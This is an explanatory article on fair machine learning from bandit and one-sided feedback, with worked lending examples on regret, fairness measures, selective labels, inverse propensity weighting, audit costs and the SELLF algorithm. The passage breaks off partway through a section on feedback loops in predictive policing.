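# Fair learning from bandit feedback: policies that see outcomes only for the decisions they make

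## What does the learner see, and what is it asked to do?

Fair learning from bandit feedback is the machine learning problem of making fair decisions about people while learning, from incomplete results, to make those decisions well. The word "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a name for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of slot machines learns only what the chosen machine pays. Similarly, a bank that turns an applicant down never learns whether that person would have repaid. Employers see the work only of the people they hire, and colleges, as Bechavod and Roth point out in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022), see the grades only of the students they admit.

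The learner is an algorithm that has to make good decisions while keeping differences in treatment within set limits. Its only evidence about either goal comes from decisions it has already made.

### One round of lending

Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020), in *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*, model the lender's problem as a sequence of T rounds with one applicant in each. A round goes like this:

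1. The lender commits to a policy π, a rule that gives every possible applicant x a probability of acceptance π(x) between 0 and 1.
2. An applicant arrives at random from a fixed population that the lender does not know. The lender sees the applicant's features x, including the group the applicant belongs to. It does not see the outcome y, which is 1 if this person would repay a loan and 0 if not.
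3. A random draw accepts the applicant with probability π(x).
4. After an acceptance the lender observes y. After a rejection it observes nothing, and the next round begins.

The learner chooses a policy before it sees the applicant, so fairness is a property of the policy over the whole population and does not depend on who applies. Bechavod and colleagues illustrate this with two rules, one that accepts every woman and no man and one that does the reverse. Each rule on its own is as unfair as possible. A policy that tosses a fair coin each round to choose between them gives every applicant a one-half probability of being accepted, so it is perfectly fair between the groups, though useless for lending.

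### Three kinds of feedback

Each decision has a loss, a number that is high when the decision is bad. Models of learning differ in how much of that loss the learner sees.

| Feedback | After accepting | After rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | the outcome | the outcome |
| Bandit | the loss from accepting | the loss from rejecting |
| One-sided | the outcome | nothing |

A weather forecaster has full information, since they see whether it rains whatever they forecast. A website that shows a visitor one of two adverts has bandit feedback, because it records whether the visitor clicked on that advert but not whether they would have clicked on the other. The lender's feedback is one-sided, which Bechavod and Roth stress is neither stronger nor weaker than bandit feedback. When the lender accepts a loan, it sees the outcome and can work out both the loss from accepting and the loss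 it would have had from rejecting. When it rejects one, it does not learn even the loss from the decision it made.

The usual loss in this literature is the 0-1 loss, which charges 1 for every mistake:

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 1 |
| Reject | 1 | 0 |

The 1 at the bottom left is the entry that causes trouble. When a lender rejects a good applicant, it loses the interest on a sound loan and the applicant loses the loan. But the lender never sees a record of the mistake, so it can't distinguish it from a correct rejection. A lender that rejects every member of some group could be wrong about most of them for years without any of those mistakes appearing in its loan records.

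### Apples, spam and bail

David Helmbold, Nick Littlestone and Philip Long introduced this model in 1992 in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, and published the full version as *Apple tasting* (2000). The name comes from a toy problem. As *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes it, a worker in a packaging plant learns to recognise rotten apples by sight, and can check a guess only by biting into the apple. If the worker throws an apple away untasted, they never find out whether it was fine. Spam filtering has the same structure, as Raman, Subedi and colleagues note in *Apple Tasting* (2023), because few users check the mail marked as spam.

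A separate line of work started from data sets in which an earlier decision-maker's choices determine whose outcomes appear. Himabindu Lakkaraju and co-authors called this "selective labels". Their main example in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) is bail, where the records show whether a defendant failed to return to court only if a judge released that defendant. The recorded outcomes are therefore not a random sample of the population. This still makes it hard to test an algorithm against the people it might replace, as D'Amour explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025). In apple tasting, the learner makes the decisions itself and can choose to taste more apples, whereas someone with a selectively labelled data set has only the outcomes that earlier decisions revealed.

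### Turning apple tasting into a bandit problem

Researchers have worked out far more algorithms for bandit feedback than for the one-sided kind, so it helps that a small trick turns the lender's problem into a bandit problem. Bechavod and colleagues add 1 to both entries in the "would default" column of the loss table:

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 2 |
| Reject | 1 | 1 |

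Both entries in the bottom row are now 1, so the lender knows the loss of a rejection without seeing the outcome. When it accepts, it sees the outcome, so it always knows the loss of the decision it made, which is all that a bandit algorithm needs.

The change doesn't affect comparisons between the learner and a rival policy, because it raises every policy's total loss by the same amount, the number of applicants who would default. If two of five applicants would default, accepting all five gives a total loss of 2 under the original table and 4 under the new one, and rejecting all five gives 3 and 5. The difference between the two policies is 1 under both tables. Standard guarantees for bandit algorithms assume losses between 0 and 1, so the lender has to halve the losses in the new table before running the algorithm. If the algorithm's excess loss on the halved scale is at most R(T), then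 on the original scale it is at most 2R(T).

The converted table is equivalent to a profit calculation. IBM Research (2021), in slides on selective labels, scores a repaid loan at 1 − c, a default at −c and a rejection at 0, where c is the cost of lending. When c is one half, doubling each payoff and subtracting the result from 1 gives the table above. A lender that counts only its own profit therefore has bandit feedback from the start, though it still does not know what the rejected loans would have paid. The equivalence also shows that the 0-1 loss assumes a default loses exactly as much as a repaid loan gains. At c = 0.9, which is closer to how lending works, a default loses nine times as much as a repaid loan gains.

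### Regret against the best fair policy

Write L(π) for the probability that policy π makes a mistake on a random applicant. Let π* be the policy with the smallest L among all those that satisfy the fairness constraint. If the learner uses policies π₁, π₂ and so on up to π_T, its regret is

Regret(T) = L(π₁) + L(π₂) + … + L(π_T) − T × L(π*).

Suppose the best fair policy gets 20% of applicants wrong and the learner averages 21%. On a million applicants, the learner makes 210,000 mistakes and the best fair policy makes 200,000, so the learner's regret is 10,000. The first 200,000 mistakes do not count toward regret because no fair policy in the comparison makes fewer.

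Regret can be negative here because it is measured against the best *fair* policy, and an unfair policy may make fewer mistakes. A learner that ignores the fairness constraint and errs on 18% of applicants has a regret of −20,000. Low regret therefore means little without a bound on unfairness, and theorems in this field nearly always state the two together.

### The fairness measures

Most of the measures compare an average acceptance probability between two groups, A and B. Below, E[π(x) | …] means the average of π(x) over the people who fit the description after the bar.

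- Acceptance rate: AR(π, g) = E[π(x) | group g]
- True positive rate: TPR(π, g) = E[π(x) | group g, y = 1]
- False positive rate: FPR(π, g) = E[π(x) | group g, y = 0]

The true positive rate is the share of a group's good applicants whom the policy accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of its bad ones. Each rate gives a constraint, with a tolerance γ for the largest difference allowed:

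- Demographic parity: |AR(π, A) − AR(π, B)| ≤ γ
- Equal opportunity: |TPR(π, A) − TPR(π, B)| ≤ γ
- Equal false positive rates: |FPR(π, A) − FPR(π, B)| ≤ γ

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal opportunity in its exact form, with γ = 0, and used "equalized odds" for the requirement that both true and false positive rates match. Bechavod and colleagues later used "equal opportunity" for a condition on false positive rates, so it is worth checking which rate a theorem is about.

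An invented lender with 1,000 applicants in each group shows how far the measures can disagree:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 600 | 400 |
| … and the lender accepts | 480 | 320 |
| Would default | 400 | 600 |
| … and the lender accepts | 120 | 180 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, this lender satisfies equal opportunity and equal false positive rates exactly, but violates demographic parity. It could achieve parity by accepting another 100 people from group B. If it picks them at random from the 500 it rejected, about 16 will repay and 84 will default, which raises group B's false positive rate from 0.30 to 0.44, far outside the tolerance. This illustrates Hardt and colleagues' first objection to demographic parity, that it lets a lender choose carefully in one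 group and carelessly in the other as long as the acceptance rates match. They also objected that it can rule out even a perfect predictor when the groups repay at different rates. The lender cannot fill in this table from its own records, because the counts of people who would repay include people it rejected.

Two further measures compare individuals. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from a distance d(x, x′) between 0 and 1 that expresses how different two people are for the purpose at hand. Individual fairness, for a yes-or-no decision, then requires

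|π(x) − π(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′) for every pair of people.

If two applicants are at distance 0.1 and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other must have at least 60%. Bechavod and Roth allow some slack α, and count a violation when π(x) − π(x′) exceeds d(x, x′) + α. An ordinary credit cut-off fails this test badly because two nearly identical applicants, one point either side of the line, are certain to get opposite decisions. The natural fix is to add some randomness to decisions near the line. Dwork and colleagues imagine a regulator imposing the distance measure or a civil rights organisation proposing it.

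Meritocratic fairness needs no distance. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, require that the learner never favour a worse applicant over a better one, and *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016) puts the rule in terms of selection probabilities. With μ(x) for the probability that applicant x would repay,

π(x) ≥ π(x′) whenever μ(x) ≥ μ(x′).

A cut-off passes this test if the lender applies it to the true μ. The lender does not know μ at the start but must still follow the rule. Until the lender can tell from the data which of two applicants is better, the only safe course is to give both the same chance.

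### Fair in every round, or over the whole run

A fairness constraint can apply to each policy that the learner uses or only to the run as a whole. Bechavod and colleagues require that, with probability at least 1 − δ for a small δ, every one of the T policies meets the constraint on the true population, not just on the data so far. The lender cannot verify this exactly, because it can only estimate the disparity of any policy less trivial than accepting everyone. They show that a learner cannot in general achieve useful regret if it must meet exactly the same tolerance γ as the policy it is compared with. So they let the learner use policies with a slightly larger disparity γ′, and compare its losses with those of the best policy that keeps to γ.

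The looser kind of constraint adds up a running total. Let v_t be the disparity of the policy in round t minus the tolerance, so that it is positive when the policy breaks the constraint and negative when the policy has room to spare. There are two ways to add:

- Signed total: v₁ + v₂ + … + v_T
- Positive total: max(v₁, 0) + max(v₂, 0) + … + max(v_T, 0)

The signed total and the positive total can differ a lot. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05, and the lender's disparity is 0.15 for 50 rounds and then zero for 100 rounds. The first 50 rounds add 50 × 0.10 = 5 to the signed total and the next 100 subtract 100 × 0.05 = 5, so it ends at zero. The positive total is 5, because later rounds below the tolerance don't offset the earlier excess. Those later rounds also do nothing for the people who applied in the first 50.

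This problem came up in constrained optimisation before it came up in lending. *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization* (2021) objects that a signed total permits violations in many rounds if other rounds satisfy the constraint by a large margin, which suits only constraints that are cumulative by nature. A monthly budget is cumulative in that sense, but equal treatment does not seem to be. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025), on sequential decisions with side constraints, uses both signed and positive totals and gives the same reason for the positive one. Even a small positive total does not show when the violations happened. A total of 1,000 over a million rounds could be an excess of 0.001 in every round, or 0.10 for each of the first 10,000 applicants and nothing afterwards.

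### How to read a rate

Theorems in this field seldom give a regret as a number. They say how it grows with T. A regret of O(√T) is at most some constant times √T, where the constant does not depend on T, and O(T^(2/3)) has the same meaning for T^(2/3). A tilde over the O means that the formula also leaves out logarithms. With the constants set to 1:

| Rounds T | √T | T^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 464 |
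| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 215,443 |

Over a million applicants, a regret of √T means one extra mistake per thousand people, and a regret of T^(2/3) means one per hundred. Both averages shrink towards zero as the number of applicants grows. If regret grows in proportion to T, the average does not shrink, and the learner's average performance never approaches that of the best fair policy.

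The simplest strategy achieves a regret of about T^(2/3). The lender accepts everyone for N rounds to collect outcomes, then uses the best fair policy according to those data. The first phase leads to at most N mistakes. Estimates from N outcomes are off by roughly 1/√N, so the second phase adds around T/√N mistakes. The two amounts balance at N = T^(2/3). With T = 1,000,000, the lender accepts 10,000 people, gets estimates that are off by about 0.01, and makes about 10,000 more mistakes over the rest of the run. Bechavod and colleagues use this strategy as their baseline and show that a learner that keeps adjusting after the first phase can reduce the regret to about √T.

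The hidden constants can be large. Raman and colleagues proved that for apple tasting with noisy outcomes and no fairness constraint, the best possible regret lies between √(LT/8) and 3√(LT log T), where L is the Littlestone dimension, a measure of the richness of the set of rules the learner competes with. For the simplest interesting case, L = 1, and a million rounds, the bounds are about 354 and 11,150 (with natural logarithms). The upper bound is larger than the 10,000 in the T^(2/3) column, which leaves out constants. Rates show which method has lower regret in the long run, but they may be a poor guide to a run of a particular length.

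Raman and colleagues found that, without noise, the number of mistakes over T rounds can follow only three rates: constant, √T or T. Feedback is one-sided because the lender learns whether a type of applicant is good only by accepting it. If every type is good except one, the lender can accept everybody, and its first bad loan identifies the bad type. If every type is bad except one, it has to search for the good one. One decent plan for a million rounds is to reject each type until its thousandth appearance and then accept it once. At most 1,000 types can appear that often, so the lender makes at most 1,000 bad loans, and it rejects the good type at most 999 times before finding it. The total is about 2√T mistakes, and no plan can beat the √T rate.

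Most earlier algorithms for apple tasting relied on random choices. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) proved that a learner doesn't need them when there is no noise, though the bound on its mistakes is then larger by a logarithmic factor. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) lets the learner choose the order of the cases, as a company does when it decides whom to interview next. In problems without noise, this freedom adds a fourth possible rate, in which the number of mistakes keeps growing but no faster than the logarithm of the number of cases.

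## Which fairness measures can be computed from the accepted cases?

A lender that promises to keep a disparity below 0.05 has to be able to measure it, and the lender has outcomes only for the people it accepted. Whether that is enough depends on the measure. Take a lender that applied one fixed rule to two groups of 1,000 applicants:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 500 | 200 |
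| … and repaid | 450 | 180 |
| Rejected | 500 | 800 |
| … and would have repaid | 150 | 220 |

The lender cannot see the last row, but it doesn't need that row to check demographic parity. Before any loan falls due, it can calculate that it accepted 50% of group A and 20% of group B. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) points out that the gap in acceptance rates is therefore easy to measure once a model is in use. Accuracy is much harder to measure because it depends on outcomes, which a lender may wait years to see even for the loans it grants.

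### Repayment among the people the lender accepted

The lender also knows that 450 of its 500 borrowers in group A repaid, as did 180 of its 200 in group B, a rate of 90% in both groups. The outcome test, a traditional check for discrimination, compares these repayment rates. If one group's borrowers repay more often than the other's, the lender presumably held that group to a higher standard.

That inference is unreliable, because the average outcome among accepted people depends on both where the bar is and how far above it they are. Suppose a lender accepts anyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying. If the accepted people in one group all have a 95% chance and those in the other all have a 75% chance, the test indicates that the lender was harsher on the first group, although both faced the same bar. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) found that the standard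 test often made errors, sometimes indicating discrimination against the group that decision-makers had favoured. Its alternative test uses acceptance rates as well as outcomes, and was almost always inconclusive where there was no discrimination.

In the example above, the outcome test shows no difference between the groups, even though the lender accepted 75% of the people in group A who would have repaid and only 45% of those in group B.

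### What the records leave open

Those two true positive rates are 450/600 and 180/400, and the lender knows only the top of each fraction. The bottom includes rejected people who would have repaid. In group A there could be anywhere from 0 to 500 of them, and in group B anywhere from 0 to 800. So the records allow these ranges:

| | Group A, true | Group A, from records | Group B, true | Group B, from records |
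|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Repayment among accepted | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| True positive rate | 0.75 | 0.47 to 1 | 0.45 | 0.18 to 1 |
| False positive rate | 0.13 | 0.09 to 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 1 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.45 to 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.18 to 0.98 |

Statisticians call a quantity "identified" if enough data would determine its value. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, note that average loss and any disparity that depends on the true outcome are not identified here without further assumptions. With ten times as many applicants and the same acceptance rule, the ranges in the table would be the same.

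Given the records, the gap in true positive rates could be anything from 0.82 in favour of group A to 0.53 in favour of group B. The two rates are equal only if the rejected people in group B would repay at a quarter of the rate of those in group A. If the rejected people in both groups would repay at the same nonzero rate, the gap favours group A. A lender claiming equal opportunity would therefore have to argue that it was far better at spotting bad risks in group B.

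Moderate assumptions can narrow the ranges a lot. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops estimators for the upper and lower bounds on a true positive rate, given a limit on how much rejected people may differ from accepted ones in ways the data do not record. In the example, if between 15% and 40% of the rejected people in each group would have repaid, the true positive rate is between 0.69 and 0.86 in group A and between 0.36 and 0.60 in group B. The ranges no longer overlap, and the rates differ by at least 0.09, so the lender knows that it is violating a tolerance of 0.05 but not by exactly how much.

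Sometimes the lender can tell that one rule is better than another without knowing how good either is. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study this for accuracy combined with demographic parity, and assume nothing about how the earlier decision-maker chose. They give a test for whether a rule could be the best available trade-off under some possible set of missing outcomes. When it could not, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. For example, suppose each group of 1,000 contains 50 people of a type that the lender always accepts and that mostly defaults. If the lender stops accepting that type, accuracy rises in both groups and both acceptance rates fall by 0.05, so the gap between them stays the same. These changes don't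 depend on the outcomes of anyone the lender had rejected.

### Inverse propensity weighting

A lender has to accept some applicants it would otherwise reject if it wants to estimate the true positive rate itself without making assumptions about them. It can choose these applicants at random and weight each one's outcome by the inverse of their probability of being accepted.

Suppose a lender accepts an applicant with features x with a known probability p(x), called the propensity. Inverse propensity weighting gives each repaid loan a weight of 1/p(x), gives defaults and rejections a weight of zero, and adds up the weights over a group. An applicant who would repay adds 1/p(x) with probability p(x) and nothing otherwise, so they add 1 on average. An applicant who would default always adds nothing. The total is therefore, on average, the number of applicants in the group who would repay, including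 those the lender rejected.

The same trick gives the true positive rate of any policy π, even one that the lender has never used:

TPR(π, g) ≈ (sum of π(x)/p(x)) ÷ (sum of 1/p(x)),

where both sums run over the accepted members of group g who repaid. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, prove a version of this formula. It requires that, among people with the same features and group, the decision to accept is unrelated to whether they would repay. This holds automatically if the lender used a random draw, while for old records it is an assumption that may be false.

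The method becomes noisy when p is small. For a person who would repay, the variance of their contribution is

p × (1/p)² − 1 = (1 − p)/p,

which is 1 at p = 1/2, 19 at p = 1/20 and 99 at p = 1/100. If the draws are independent, the variance of the total is the sum of these terms over everyone who would repay.

The method fails differently at p = 0. The weight 1/p is undefined, but the lender would never notice, because a person with no chance of acceptance never appears among the repaid loans. Under the original rule, the lender accepted 200 people in group B with certainty and gave the other 800 no chance. The weighted count of people who would repay is 180 × 1 = 180, and the estimated true positive rate is 180/180 = 1. The count misses the 220 people among those 800 who would have repaid. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) proved in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that, in general,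 the estimate leaves out on average exactly the reward that the policy under evaluation would get from actions the old policy never took.

This can mislead a learner as well as an auditor. In an example with rewards between −1 and 0, Sachdeva and colleagues show that a learner may prefer a policy with an expected reward of −0.7 over one with −0.1, even with unlimited data, if the worse policy takes untried actions at least 60% of the time. This happens because the estimate counts untried actions as zero, the highest possible reward.

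### What forty loans reveal

Suppose the lender now accepts 40 of the 800 rejected people in group B at random. Each had a 1/20 chance of being accepted, so each repaid loan counts 20 times. Since 220 of the 800 would repay, 11 of the 40 will repay on average. If 11 do, the lender estimates that 11 × 20 = 220 of the rejected people would have repaid, and that the original rule's true positive rate is 180/(180 + 220) = 0.45.

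The number who repay will vary around 11 with a standard deviation of about 2.75, so the estimate of 220 has a standard error of about 55. Estimates one standard error below and above 220, at 165 and 275, would give true positive rates of 0.52 and 0.40. If the lender instead made a separate 1-in-20 draw for each rejected person, as the variance formula assumes, the standard error would be √(220 × 19), or about 65, because the number of loans would vary too.

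If the lender also accepts 40 of the rejected people in group A, it gets a range of about 0.71 to 0.80 for that group. It can then be fairly sure there is a gap, which it would estimate at 0.30 with a standard error of about 0.08. Enforcing a tolerance of 0.05 would take many more loans. Reducing the standard error of the gap to 0.025 would require about 240 in each group, and roughly 340 of those 480 borrowers would default.

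Das, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Cost Efficient Fairness Audit Under Partial Feedback*, work out how much an audit of this kind must cost. Their auditor can use the records of accepted people for free, but pays a small fee to examine a rejected applicant and a larger amount whenever it grants a loan that goes bad. The number of extra loans needed to estimate a group's true positive rate grows in proportion to

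(share of the group rejected) ÷ (share of the group who would repay × ε²),

where ε is the precision required. In the example this ratio is 2.4 times as large for group B as for group A, so the group that the lender turned away more often needs the most exploration. Das and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the population, no method can cost less than theirs in general, apart from logarithmic factors.

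Das and colleagues' method saves money by looking only at applicants from the group it currently needs to learn about. On data about incomes and law-school admissions, their algorithms cost around half as much as natural alternatives. The theorem requires far more data than the experiments, though. To distinguish a disparity of at most γ from one above γ + 0.1 with 95% confidence, the auditor in the proof continues until it has seen about 332,000 people with each outcome in each of two groups. In one comparison, Das and colleagues capped that number at 1,000 so that the code would finish in reasonable time.

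Some lenders have run this kind of experiment on real customers. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes data from Kreditech, a German company that granted 1,967 small loans without scoring the applicants. These loans defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of loans it had approved in the usual way.

### Fairness measured only on accepted people

Many lenders have no such sample, and may build and test a model on accepted people as if they represented all applicants. Kallus and Zhou showed in 2018 that a fairness correction made on selected data like this can fail in the wider population. They used records of the New York police's stop-and-frisk searches to train a model that chooses whom to stop, and adjusted its cut-offs so that it targeted 11% of the innocent people in every racial group in those records. When they reweighted the records to match the racial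 make-up of the city's precincts, the rate was still 11% for white people but 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people. These estimates assume that stopped people otherwise resemble their neighbours of the same race.

They also proved a general result for cases where the earlier decision-maker gave one group more benefit of the doubt than another. Under conditions they spell out, a model that equalises true positive rates on the resulting records will in reality have a lower true positive rate for the group that got less.

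Coston and colleagues found the same kind of error in a lending simulation based on 7,414 applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had funded 45% of them. The outcomes of the unfunded applications were unknown, so the researchers simulated funding decisions and defaults from models fitted to the real data. This let them check each method against every applicant. Testing only on funded applicants understated the disparities of all the methods compared.

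Equal opportunity cannot be measured from the accepted cases alone. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the disparity measured on accepted people is always zero. Every good applicant in that group was, by definition, accepted, so the true positive rate is 100% for every demographic group. A lender that accepts one good applicant in a thousand from group B would still appear to treat the groups equally.

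Valdrighi and colleagues prove that two other measures can also look equal among accepted applicants when they are unequal among all applicants. Accuracy parity requires the lender to make correct decisions equally often in each group. Qualification parity requires equal shares of each group to be able to repay, which is a sensible long-run goal if loans affect later credit scores. In the example, accuracy and the share who repay are both 90% in each group among the accepted. Among all applicants, 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, and the lender's decisions are correct for 80% of group A and 76% of group B.

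### Filling in the missing outcomes

Another approach, which lenders call reject inference, is to train a predictor on the accepted people and use its predictions as outcomes for the rejected. Kozodoi, Lessmann and Alamgir (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, found that reject inference had only modest potential to improve credit scoring models, and that correcting the way lenders evaluate those models was much more promising. Valdrighi and colleagues give short formulas for how reject inference affects measured fairness.

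Write r for the share of a group that the lender rejects. Let e be the predictor's error on those rejected people, meaning the share it predicts would repay minus the share who really would. Filling in the outcomes changes the group's apparent share of good applicants by r × e. With subscripts for the groups, the measured disparities are:

- Qualification parity: true disparity + (r_A e_A − r_B e_B)
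- Accuracy parity: true disparity − (r_A e_A − r_B e_B)

For equal opportunity, filling in outcomes changes only the bottom of the fraction, because the lender already knows how many accepted people repaid. If s is the share of the group that counts as good after filling in, then

measured TPR = true TPR × (1 − r e/s).

Suppose that the predictor is right on average about group A but predicts that only 7.5% of group B's rejected applicants would repay, when 27.5% would. Then r = 0.8, e = −0.20 and s = 0.24, and the three measures become:

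| | Group A | Group B, true | Group B, filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who would repay | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| True positive rate | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

The gap in true positive rates does not appear in the data because the predictor underestimates group B's qualification. The same error makes the gap in qualification look larger than it is, and makes the lender's decisions look more accurate for group B than for group A. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a learning algorithm could exploit such errors, reducing the measured disparity without changing the true one.

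They then give conditions that rule this out. For qualification and accuracy parity with a tolerance of γ, it is enough that the measured disparity is at most γ/2 and that r_A e_A − r_B e_B is between −γ/2 and γ/2. For equal opportunity, it is enough that the measured disparity is at most (1 − v)γ/2 and that the groups' values of r e/s differ by at most the same amount, where v is the larger of those values. These conditions are strict. With γ = 0.05 and perfect predictions for group A, the predictor's count of the people who would repay among group B's 800 rejected applicants could be off by only about 10.

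The lender cannot check that directly, since e concerns people whose outcomes it never saw. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it by inverse propensity weighting, using everyone accepted under any of the policies tried so far. Pooling the policies makes the weights less extreme. For example, a type of applicant with a 10% chance of acceptance under each of three policies has a 27% chance of acceptance under at least one of them. They then add a safety margin to the weighted estimate. The margin shrinks as the number of accepted people grows and widens as the average squared weight grows. The weights are large when the people the current policy rejects look unlike anyone the lender has accepted before.

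The final guarantee does not follow from this bound. The bound limits e only from above, which restricts how far the predictor can overestimate repayment, but the proof uses it as a limit on errors in both directions. Suppose the estimated error for group B is −0.20, the margin is 0.20, and the error and margin for group A are negligible. The bound for group B is then zero and all the conditions for equal opportunity hold, although the true gap in the example is 0.30. A bound on the absolute value of e would repair the argument.

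### The learning algorithm and its results

Valdrighi and colleagues build an algorithm called SELLF on these results. It is based on PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that improves a policy in small steps. SELLF adds a penalty whenever the measured disparity exceeds γ/2 and another that grows with the average squared weight. The second penalty pushes the learner to accept some people it would otherwise reject, which keeps its estimates for them reliable. Meanwhile, the predictor trains on the accepted cases, weighted to correct for how they were selected.

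They tested it in three simulations that start from real data and use invented rules for how people change. In the lending simulation, a person's credit score rises by one step after a repaid loan and falls by one step after a default. The other two simulate bail decisions based on American court records and admission to a preparatory course for a Brazilian national exam. The tolerance was 0.05 in all three. The table gives the average true disparity in each simulation, and the reward in the lending simulation, where every learner started with 1,000.

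| | Lending: gap in true positive rate | Lending: reward | Bail: gap in accuracy | Admission: gap in qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.38 | 1,625 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| POCAR | 0.37 | 1,627 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| FOCOPS | 0.41 | 1,627 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| ELBERT | 0.30 | 1,630 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| POCAR with all outcomes | 0.05 | 1,157 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

PPO ignores fairness. The earlier methods POCAR, FOCOPS and ELBERT try to limit disparity, which they measured on accepted people in these tests. That measure is always zero in the lending simulation, so they had nothing to correct and performed much like PPO. SELLF kept the gap within the tolerance but gave up more than half the profit. It still earned more than the version of POCAR that could see every outcome, so that version does not set an upper limit on what a learner could achieve. In the admission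 simulation, no method brought the gap close to 0.05, because the students' starting qualifications matter far more than the admission decisions.

Valdrighi and colleagues trained each algorithm once and then ran it ten times, so it's unclear how much the results would vary between training runs. They also tried a variant that always rejects anyone whose chance of acceptance is below 25%. This breaks the assumption behind the weights, that everyone the lender might reject had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy. The variant still kept the lending gap at 0.05 and earned 1,326.

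SELLF did less well in the lending simulation when Valdrighi and colleagues changed the fairness measure to accuracy parity. Its gap was 0.07, outside the tolerance, while PPO's was 0.04 even though PPO wasn't trained to be fair. Accurate decisions are also profitable, so training for profit gave PPO little incentive to be less accurate for one group. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest that the extra applicants SELLF accepts in order to learn more included too many who defaulted. In the bail simulation with equal opportunity as the measure, FOCOPS and the variant with the 25% cut-off achieved a gap of zero by refusing bail to everyone.

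## What goes wrong if the learner never explores?

A lender that never explores makes only the loans that its current estimates recommend. If it overestimates how often a group repays, it lends to that group, sees more defaults than it expected and lowers its estimate. If it underestimates the repayment rate and so makes no loans to the group, it collects no new outcomes and the estimate stays too low.

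### Ten loans and a permanent rejection

Suppose a lender breaks even when 80% of borrowers repay, and 85% of the applicants in some group would repay. The lender does not know the second figure. It makes ten loans to the group, and stops lending to it if fewer than eight borrowers repay. The chance that exactly k of them repay is

(10 choose k) × 0.85^k × 0.15^(10 − k),

which is 0.276 for k = 8, 0.347 for k = 9 and 0.197 for k = 10. These add up to 0.82, so the lender has an 18% chance of shutting out a creditworthy group. It makes no more loans to the group after that, so it never finds out.

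If the lender instead approves a group that it should reject, the mistake doesn't last. A group with a true repayment rate of 75% has a 53% chance of passing the same test, but it then keeps getting loans, and after a few hundred the lender can see that the rate is too low.

Making more loans before deciding helps, though not quickly:

| First loans | Lender stops if fewer than | Chance of shutting out the group |
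|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 repay | 16% |
| 10 | 8 repay | 18% |
| 50 | 40 repay | 12% |
| 200 | 160 repay | 2% |

A lender needs many loans to tell an 85% repayment rate from an 80% one. The chance of a shut-out is slightly lower with five loans than with ten only because repayments are counted in whole numbers. With nine loans, the lender needs eight repayments to reach 80%, and the chance of a shut-out is 40%.

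These figures assume the lender checks only once. A lender that updates its estimate after every loan has many more chances to stop. If it checks after every loan from the tenth onward and stops the first time the repayment rate is below 80%, it has a 55% chance of eventually shutting the group out. If it checks from the first loan, the chance is 71%.

Smaller groups are more likely to be shut out by mistake because the lender has fewer loans to judge them by. Suppose two groups both repay at 85%, and after a year the lender has made 200 loans in one and 10 in the other. If the lender checks repayment once at that point, it has a 2% chance of shutting out the larger group and an 18% chance of shutting out the smaller one.

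If a repaid loan earns 0.2 and a default costs 0.8, a loan to this group earns 0.85 × 0.2 − 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.05 on average. A lender that rejects the whole group forgoes this 0.05 each time a member applies, so its regret grows in proportion to T. On average, 85 of every 100 members it turns away would have repaid.

Applicants in this example have no distinguishing features. Wei (2020) studies the same simple setting in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, then discusses what carries over to the general problem. Features give a learner more ways to go wrong, but they can also help it recover.

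### Patrols that find crime where they look

Police forces can fall into a similar loop. Predictive policing software uses past incidents to recommend where to patrol, officers find crimes where they patrol, and those crimes become data for the next recommendation. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of red balls for neighbourhood A and black balls for neighbourhood B. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

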